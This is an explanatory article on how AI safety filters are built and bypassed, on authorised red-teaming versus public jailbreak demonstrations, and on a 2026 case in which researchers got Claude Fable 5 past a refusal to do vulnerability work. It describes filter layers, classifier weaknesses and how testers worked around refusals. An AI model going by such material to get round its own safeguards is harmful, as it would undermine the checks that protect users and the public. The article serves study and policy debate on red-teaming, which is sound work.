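# Authorised red-teaming and public misuse demonstrations of AI safety filters

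## Safety filters, red-teaming and misuse demonstrations

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to stop those models from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or working code for a cyberattack. A safety filter is any layer that stops a deployed model (one already available to users) from producing harmful content. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safety filters. No developer is known to have built a filter that withstands every jailbreak, and many people look for the gaps. Some work under an agreement with the developer, while others have no agreement and show the public what the model produced. Observers often confuse these two kinds of work, or are too quick to assume that private testing is responsible and public demonstrations are reckless. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a filter consists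 of, because a claim to have "broken" one can mean several different things.

### The layers of a safety filter

The innermost layer is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The strength of this layer varies a good deal, even between models from one company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a set of the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

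Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model and usually smaller, that check what the user types and what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower model, which OpenAI has trained to categorise each answer using a list of threats and to block high-risk answers. For the two more capable models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that track the model's internal activity while it generates a reply and can hold the reply back until a further check has run.

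Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer can choose which mistake it would rather make. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that ordinary users would meet more refusals. A tester's prompt can therefore get past the classifiers without yielding anything dangerous, because the request may be one of the harmless ones that the margin is meant to block.

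Account monitoring uses automated systems to look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. When an account crosses a set threshold, OpenAI reviews it, sometimes by hand, and may restrict, suspend or ban it. Monitoring can also affect the model's trained refusals. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declines a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also relaxes some blocks for vetted biologists and security professionals. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and face different filters, which is one reason a tester's result may not hold for other users.

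### Why one gap is seldom enough

Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts against a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%. Trained refusal alone had stopped about one attempt in seven, and the classifiers stopped roughly 95% of the rest.

This is partly because the layers tend to fail on different prompts. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep their errors from coinciding. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer in 5.7% of cases in OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of the examples in a different and deliberately difficult biology set. If the errors were independent, about 0.3% of such requests would get past both layers (0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.003). This figure is only a rough illustration because the test sets differ, and it probably understates how many would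 get through, because attackers search for prompts on which every layer fails at once, and the two rates can't simply be multiplied in that case.

The length of a serious project also makes it harder for the attacker. OpenAI assumes that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected that the attackers it was considering would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step has to work for each one, and every failed attempt adds to the record that account monitoring uses.

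This reasoning suits weapons and cyberattacks. It applies much less well to harms that a single reply can cause, such as an item of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or a message that encourages a suicidal user to act. Account monitoring can respond to these only after the harm is done.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Serious misuse usually takes many steps, so developers care a great deal about how broadly a jailbreak works. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each, so an attacker can use it for a whole project. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set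 of cybersecurity exercises, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Organisations draw the line between narrow and universal jailbreaks differently. Anthropic's 2025 report reserved its most serious category for jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information on most questions within a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, set a higher threshold of success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A prompt that worked on 60% of requests might therefore count as universal under the first definition but not the second. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a graded score instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the forum's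 November 2026 draft runs from zero, for a jailbreak that works on one specific action or target, to three, for one that covers at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

Breadth alone does not make a jailbreak dangerous. The Forum's draft gives more weight to uplift, AI safety researchers' term for how much a model's output adds to what a would-be wrongdoer could already do. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale of July 2026 gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, however many tasks it works on.

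Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the red team he leads at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed about 10 minutes to break one model's filters and over seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder, and it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every reported round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours.

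FAR.AI got a different result for GPT-5.6 Sol less than three weeks after OpenAI published its safety report. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two findings are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, while AISI's specialists could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI had also worked to close the gaps AISI reported before launch. A test that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists. Resistance can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 and adjusted the models' refusals in response, according to a passage of its safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2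 Astra and Sol*.

### Red-teaming and misuse demonstrations

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its failures. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a red team in security work is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation. AI researchers borrowed the term but use it more loosely. Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who test released models, with or without explicit consent. Calling a test "red-teaming" therefore does not mean that anybody agreed to it, although readers who know the term from computer security may well assume so.

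A misuse demonstration is published evidence that a model produces harmful content or assistance. One piece of work can be both red-teaming and a misuse demonstration, since the first is an activity and the second is a publication. A red team wants to find as many failures as it can so that someone can repair them, while a demonstrator wants to convince an audience, for which one striking success may be enough.

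The difference in aims helps explain why public posts and company reports often seem to disagree. Davies and his team needed about five hours to get past one model's filter on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful content, because the developer had concentrated its effort on biology. A company's report that its filter is robust and a user's post of a shocking answer can therefore both be true.

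Developers' own staff do much of the red-teaming, partly with automated tools. Contractors also take part. For example, four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its release. Government institutes, including AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test models by arrangement with developers. Bounty hunters look for flaws that a developer has offered to pay for. Academics often test models that are already public and write up the results as papers.

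The people who produce misuse demonstrations partly overlap with red-teamers. Journalists and campaign groups can open ordinary accounts and record what a member of the public would get. Hobbyists post screenshots. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator did so with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Security firms, which have a commercial incentive, also publicise their successes. *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) is a press release from AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company, about its own "controlled red-team testing", a phrase that does not make clear whether Anthropic had agreed to the testing.

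### Authorised or not, published or not

The tester's profession is thus a poor guide to the kind of test. It is more useful to ask separately about permission and publication. A test is authorised if someone entitled to permit it has done so, within a stated scope. Publication concerns who learns of the result. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

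| | Not published | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | A developer hires a contractor to attack a new chatbot. The contractor reports its findings to the developer alone. | A government institute tests a chatbot by agreement with the developer, then puts a summary of the failures on its website. |
| Not authorised | A student gets past a chatbot's filter at home out of curiosity, saves the answers and tells nobody. | A campaign group opens an ordinary account, obtains harmful answers and sends screenshots to newspapers. |

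The usual contrast between "authorised and private" and "unauthorised and public" work covers the contractor and the campaign group but not the institute or the student.

Some tests are both authorised and public, and some are neither. AISI tested GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI published the unflattering result. A reporter also watched four experts from AISI's red team extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes the session but withholds the system's name for safety reasons. Tests that are neither authorised nor published leave few traces, so nobody knows how many there are. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that some researchers, unsure what they were allowed to release, shared their findings only with close contacts. Unauthorised, unpublished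 testing also includes criminals' searches for jailbreaks, which a developer's monitoring system may not easily distinguish from a cautious researcher's work.

Classifying a test correctly does not show how much harm it does. Suppose the contractor in the table obtained a complete and accurate recipe for a toxin and kept it on a poorly secured laptop, while the campaign group blacked out the dangerous lines of an answer that any chemistry student could have looked up. The authorised, private test would then have created the greater danger. If the campaign group had instead published a working universal jailbreak, its test would probably have been the more dangerous one.

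The harm from a test depends on what it produced, who can access the output and how much uplift it gives them. It also depends on whether producing the material is itself harmful, as it can be with CSAM. A developer's permission does not by itself change any of these facts, and secrecy changes only who can access the output.

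## Three tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, a government institute, a pseudonymous hacker and a team of Amazon researchers had each tested its safety filters. On 12 June, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every user.

### The launch and the bounty before it

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on the same day that it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. The two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and those organisations use it without the cybersecurity filters. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable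 5's filters would therefore have something close to Mythos 5, so even reports of small gaps drew attention.

In its launch post, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for flaws they report under its rules) had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make this result less impressive. The bounty had a public and a private part. In the public part, which Anthropic estimated at about 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with filters similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. Only the private part tested Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a determined attacker might.

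Anthropic acknowledged these limits. It expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, had already got the filtered Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting an earlier method to the launch version of the filters.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

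Anthropic authorised this test, giving AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters for open-ended testing at the institute's discretion. Within a few hours, AISI's red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

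AISI shared these interim findings with Anthropic, which published them in the system card on launch day. Xander Davies of AISI announced them on X the same day. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him describing "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The findings in the system card include times and outcomes but no prompts, so readers could learn that the filters could be weakened but not how. Davies's post added little to what Anthropic itself had published.

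In the launch post, Anthropic acknowledged AISI's progress and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect an attacker before the damage spread. AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The six hours AISI needed to break GPT-5.5's filters therefore do not show which model was stronger.

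### Pliny the Liberator's screenshots

Shortly after the launch, the hacker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also released what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types. No public account mentions an agreement with Anthropic or a private report to the company beforehand.

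Anthropic replied through the press. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic said Pliny had got the model to continue after it declined, a weakness of nearly all language models, but that the separate classifiers guarding against the most serious misuse had stayed in place. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

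Anthropic's reply defines "jailbreak" more narrowly than many people do. Talking a model out of its trained refusal gets past one layer of the filter, but Anthropic counted only methods that also defeat the core protections and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition it may well have been right, but only Anthropic could check its records, so outsiders had to take its word about which model wrote which answer. But the security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated without qualification that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

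### Amazon's report

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after launch and wrote a report describing a way to get past its filters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion committed since 2023, and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon did not publish the report. Anthropic showed a copy to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, and most of what the public knows about the report comes from her and Anthropic.

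Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave three Claude models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then used different prompts and several manual steps to get it to do related work. Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

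Whether Anthropic permitted this test is not public. As a Glasswing launch partner, Amazon had legitimate access to Mythos, and any customer could use Fable 5, but access to a model does not by itself give a tester permission to attack its filters. Accounts of why Amazon ran the test conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a WIRED journalist's report that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. An anonymous source told Mowshowitz that the White House had asked Amazon to run the test. Even if that is true, a White House request would not amount to Anthropic's consent.

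It is also unclear who heard about the finding first. Herrera and Nolan (2026) give the fullest account in *The week that changed AI*, based on more than half a dozen people involved. In their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Financial Times, which Mowshowitz also quotes, reported instead that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday 12 June and raised broad concerns about advanced models rather than a problem specific to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan also report those broad concerns, so the accounts differ mainly on the day and on whether Jassy mentioned the jailbreak.

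### The export-control order

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order required a government licence before the company could make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality and disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

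The government appears to have wanted this result. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the company could not keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

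The effects went well beyond people who might have misused the model. A British MP complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Mowshowitz pointed out that the ban on foreign users also threatened to shut out AISI. That would have stopped the only one of the three tests that had documented permission from Anthropic. AISI had been trying to extend its jailbreak so that the company could learn from it.

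Amazon's unpublished report had the largest consequences. It reached a cabinet member and led to the model being taken offline, while the known result of Pliny's screenshots, which anyone on X could view, was a rebuttal. Amazon's report may not have been the only influence on officials. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that claims by a second, unnamed researcher had also alarmed them, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports calls from at least five other companies. Anthropic, however, understood that only one potential jailbreak had reached the government.

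One case is also weak evidence about private reports in general. The administration that received this one was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a claim that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The episode may still change what developers are willing to share. In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, Ma (2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that AI companies might become less inclined to talk to the government about possible vulnerabilities.

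### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, published the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined. Sacks argued that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, although it presented itself as the industry's most careful company and had wanted Mythos treated as a cyberweapon.

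Officials who spoke to Politico supported him. In passages Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, they describe three calls in which they urged Amodei to take the model down voluntarily. One says they had been "begging them for hours". Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment.

People close to Anthropic give a different account. They say the government called at 1 p.m. on the Friday, cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models. One denied that there had been any begging or offer to work together. A source close to the company also told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had provided only verbal evidence.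 The company had read a report it believed was the basis for the order, but the letter did not confirm this.

Neither side disputes that officials wanted Fable 5 offline on Friday afternoon and that Amodei did not agree. So "refused to pull the model" is a fair description, at least for those few hours. "Refused to fix the flaw" is much harder to support, because Anthropic trained a fix for the reported technique and announced it 18 days after the order. Some of that time went on negotiation, but a new classifier needs training and testing, and it is hard to see how the company could have produced one in 90 minutes for a flaw that nobody had specified. Sacks was also passing on what he had heard from people inside and outside government.

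Mowshowitz thought the government's demand was baseless but argued that Anthropic should have taken the model down while it made its case, partly to set a precedent that developers comply when a government raises a security concern. His argument applies whether or not this jailbreak was dangerous, because officials will sometimes have to act before anyone knows how serious a flaw is.

### How much the technique unlocked

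After the order, Anthropic ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the outputs in the report gave attackers no help they couldn't have got elsewhere without a jailbreak.

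Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter that made the same point, but by Moussouris's account her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter does not independently confirm the test. It better supports the more general claim that finding and repairing flaws of this kind had become routine for many models.

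The administration was less concerned with the particular flaws than with the model behind the filter. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. Sacks likewise found it hard to call any bypass minor if it gave access to a cyberweapon. This concern is reasonable, because a technique that produces something harmless on easy examples might produce something dangerous on harder ones. Showing that weaker models can match the easy examples would not rule that out.

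Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could settle the matter. A tester would use Fable 5 with Amazon's technique to attack real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that weaker models could not. The tester wouldn't know where the flaw was, and the result would be compared with attempts using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. On 26 June CNAS still described the severity of the flaw as contested. Nobody has publicly produced an output that exceeded what other models offered, which favours Anthropic's claim but doesn't prove it.

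Moussouris went further and denied that there had been a jailbreak. In her view, the prompts were ordinary defensive requests. People who protect software need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and write a test to confirm the fix. Her opinion carries weight because she has read the report and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, though Anthropic chose to show her the report.

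She is more persuasive about the harm than about the word "jailbreak". Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request, and they then found another way to get closely related help, which is a jailbreak in the plain sense of the word. Anthropic itself called it a bypass, though a borderline case in which the technique reached only routine defensive work within the filter's safety margin. People can disagree about such a case in good faith because a defender uses code demonstrating an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and needs repair, while an attacker can use the same code to start a break-in.

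### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun working with Amazon and other companies to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity, later named the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework.

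The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. This figure does not measure how well the filter blocks other techniques. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. If the old filters were already that strong, the order looks harder to justify on technical grounds.

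The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but did not say how many more. At launch, it said that requests went to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure averages over all users, so it is a poor guide to how often specialists are blocked. Independent testers had run into heavy blocking even before the change. In a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the rate at which Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 is 100% on ProgramBench, a test of programming skill.

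Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had now happened, since people who secure software do routine coding and debugging every day. Most of their organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found able to identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, the change did little to hinder attackers while causing defenders some inconvenience.

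Anthropic later moved partway toward Moussouris's position. It kept Fable 5's filters for Claude Opus 5, except that all users of that model can now search source code for vulnerabilities. The filters still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Allowing source code searches carries less risk with Opus 5 because it is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds. Anthropic widened the safety margin further for Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking. Even so, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that model's safety report, notes that false alarms were less of a problem than when Fable 5 first appeared.

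## Authorisation by the developer

Anthropic let AISI test Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters as the institute saw fit. Most testers work under tighter terms, and "authorised" work can involve very different agreements. A tester may be free to publish a critical report or may have promised never to tell anyone what they found.

### The parts of a testing agreement

A developer can give permission only for its own systems. A tester whom Anthropic allows to attack Claude does not have permission to try the same prompt on ChatGPT, even though a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Permission also has to come from someone who can speak for the company, which can be hard to establish when a tester deals mainly with one or two of its researchers.

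The agreement has to set out which models and harms the tester may probe. Bounties tend to be narrow. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants look for universal jailbreaks that get past the company's classifiers and produce detailed answers to a fixed set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic gives them the questions and free access to a version of its most advanced model, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. Participants have to report flaws in Anthropic's servers under a separate policy.

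A successful test produces dangerous text, so the agreement should also cover what the tester may do with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts with outside assessors. These contracts treat any output from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information and require the assessor to take all reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anthropic's bounty page forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks but gives no rules for storing or deleting harmful answers, though the non-disclosure agreement they sign may include some. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever participants submit, including jailbreaks they may not disclose themselves.

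In return, the tester gets some protection. A tester who tries to obtain harmful answers normally breaks the developer's usage rules and can lose their account. Permission removes that risk as long as the tester stays within scope. This protection is narrower than a legal safe harbour, which can cover good-faith testers who have never joined a programme. Many authorised testers also get paid. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and says the amount never depends on the result. Bounty hunters are in a weaker position, because they earn money only if they succeed and the developer decides whether they have.

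Developers have kept most of the power to judge how serious a finding is and to control its publication, but their programmes differ a good deal.

### Three programmes for outside testers

OpenAI's biology bounty resembles Anthropic's. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology safety questions in a fresh conversation without setting off moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top award.

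After Fable 5 returned to users, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programme's terms, which are much more open than those of either biology bounty.

| | Anthropic's biology bounty | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's cyber programme |
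|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Anyone |
| Top award | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Who judges a submission | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the tester may reveal | That the programme exists and that they take part in it | Nothing about prompts, answers, findings or communications | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
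| Telling other affected developers | Not without Anthropic's consent | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade submissions themselves, using rubrics outsiders can't see, and have a reason to grade them low. Developers like to announce that their filters survived outside testing, and they can't credibly do so after confirming a universal jailbreak. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, reports that developers listen to his organisation's findings but dispute how severe they are. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

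Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published when it launched the open programme, partly limits its discretion over grades. The scale adds up scores for uplift, breadth, the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Anthropic may raise the resulting grade but not lower it. The scores still depend on judgement, particularly for uplift. A technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers could obtain it, while one that is already public gets the full score. This is reasonable as a measure of present danger, since fewer attackers can use a secret technique, but it also means that a developer can hold down the recorded severity of its jailbreaks by keeping testers quiet.

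### Secrecy after the repair

Companies have a good reason to demand some secrecy. If a tester posts a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the NDAs last long after the danger has passed, and so protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Anthropic's biology terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and the published part of OpenAI's terms sets no end date.

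In ordinary software security, by contrast, researchers traditionally kept a flaw quiet for a few months while the company repaired it, and then published. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish that custom, asks in an article why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Such agreements also keep governments and customers from learning how often testers defeat a company's filters or how long the company takes to respond.

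A developer could reply that a fix seldom blocks every version of a technique. A detailed account of a fixed jailbreak might help someone find a variation that still works, or try the original on a rival's model. This is a strong argument for keeping the prompts and the details of the technique secret, but a much weaker one for stopping a tester from saying that they found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May. Anthropic published AISI's findings on Fable 5 at about that level of detail.

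Another argument against the present NDAs is that a jailbreak may also work on a rival's model, and the rival can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard of. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest narrower agreements that would keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but let testers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Testers could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from these terms, but their proposal addresses most of the concern about early release.

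They also argue that Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure, since the company started it soon after the government's order against Fable 5. The timing fits, but the nature of software flaws may also explain the openness. Publishing these flaws helps defenders repair their systems, and Anthropic notes that the security community has long thought this benefit outweighs the help to attackers. Nobody can patch a toxin, which justifies stricter secrecy about what a model wrote on biology but does not explain why a tester should stay silent about the existence of a jailbreak that no longer works.

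### What evaluators may publish

Professional evaluators usually see and publish more than bounty hunters do. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' capabilities and risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR (2026) wrote that both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that METR had changed none of its conclusions because of it. It also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Even if a company never uses this power, readers of a favourable report can't tell what the evaluator would have published without it.

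METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies could veto the report, but each could remove non-public details. Each could also withdraw before approving the release of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Better contract terms would not remove this influence, because METR depends on the companies to invite it back.

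Disclosure terms don't always get more open over time. Between July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

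Anthropic went furthest in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

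METR is the only evaluator with this arrangement. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. This requirement seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own view of what outside evaluation needs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the company's four conditions for evaluators of leading models, one of which is freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review.

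Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of evidence. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This study was separate from the October arrangement, and Anthropic cut much of the supporting evidence. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the very risk METR was worried about. This second reason appeals to the public interest and may well be right, but it also favours the company, and outsiders cannot see the material they would need to judge it.

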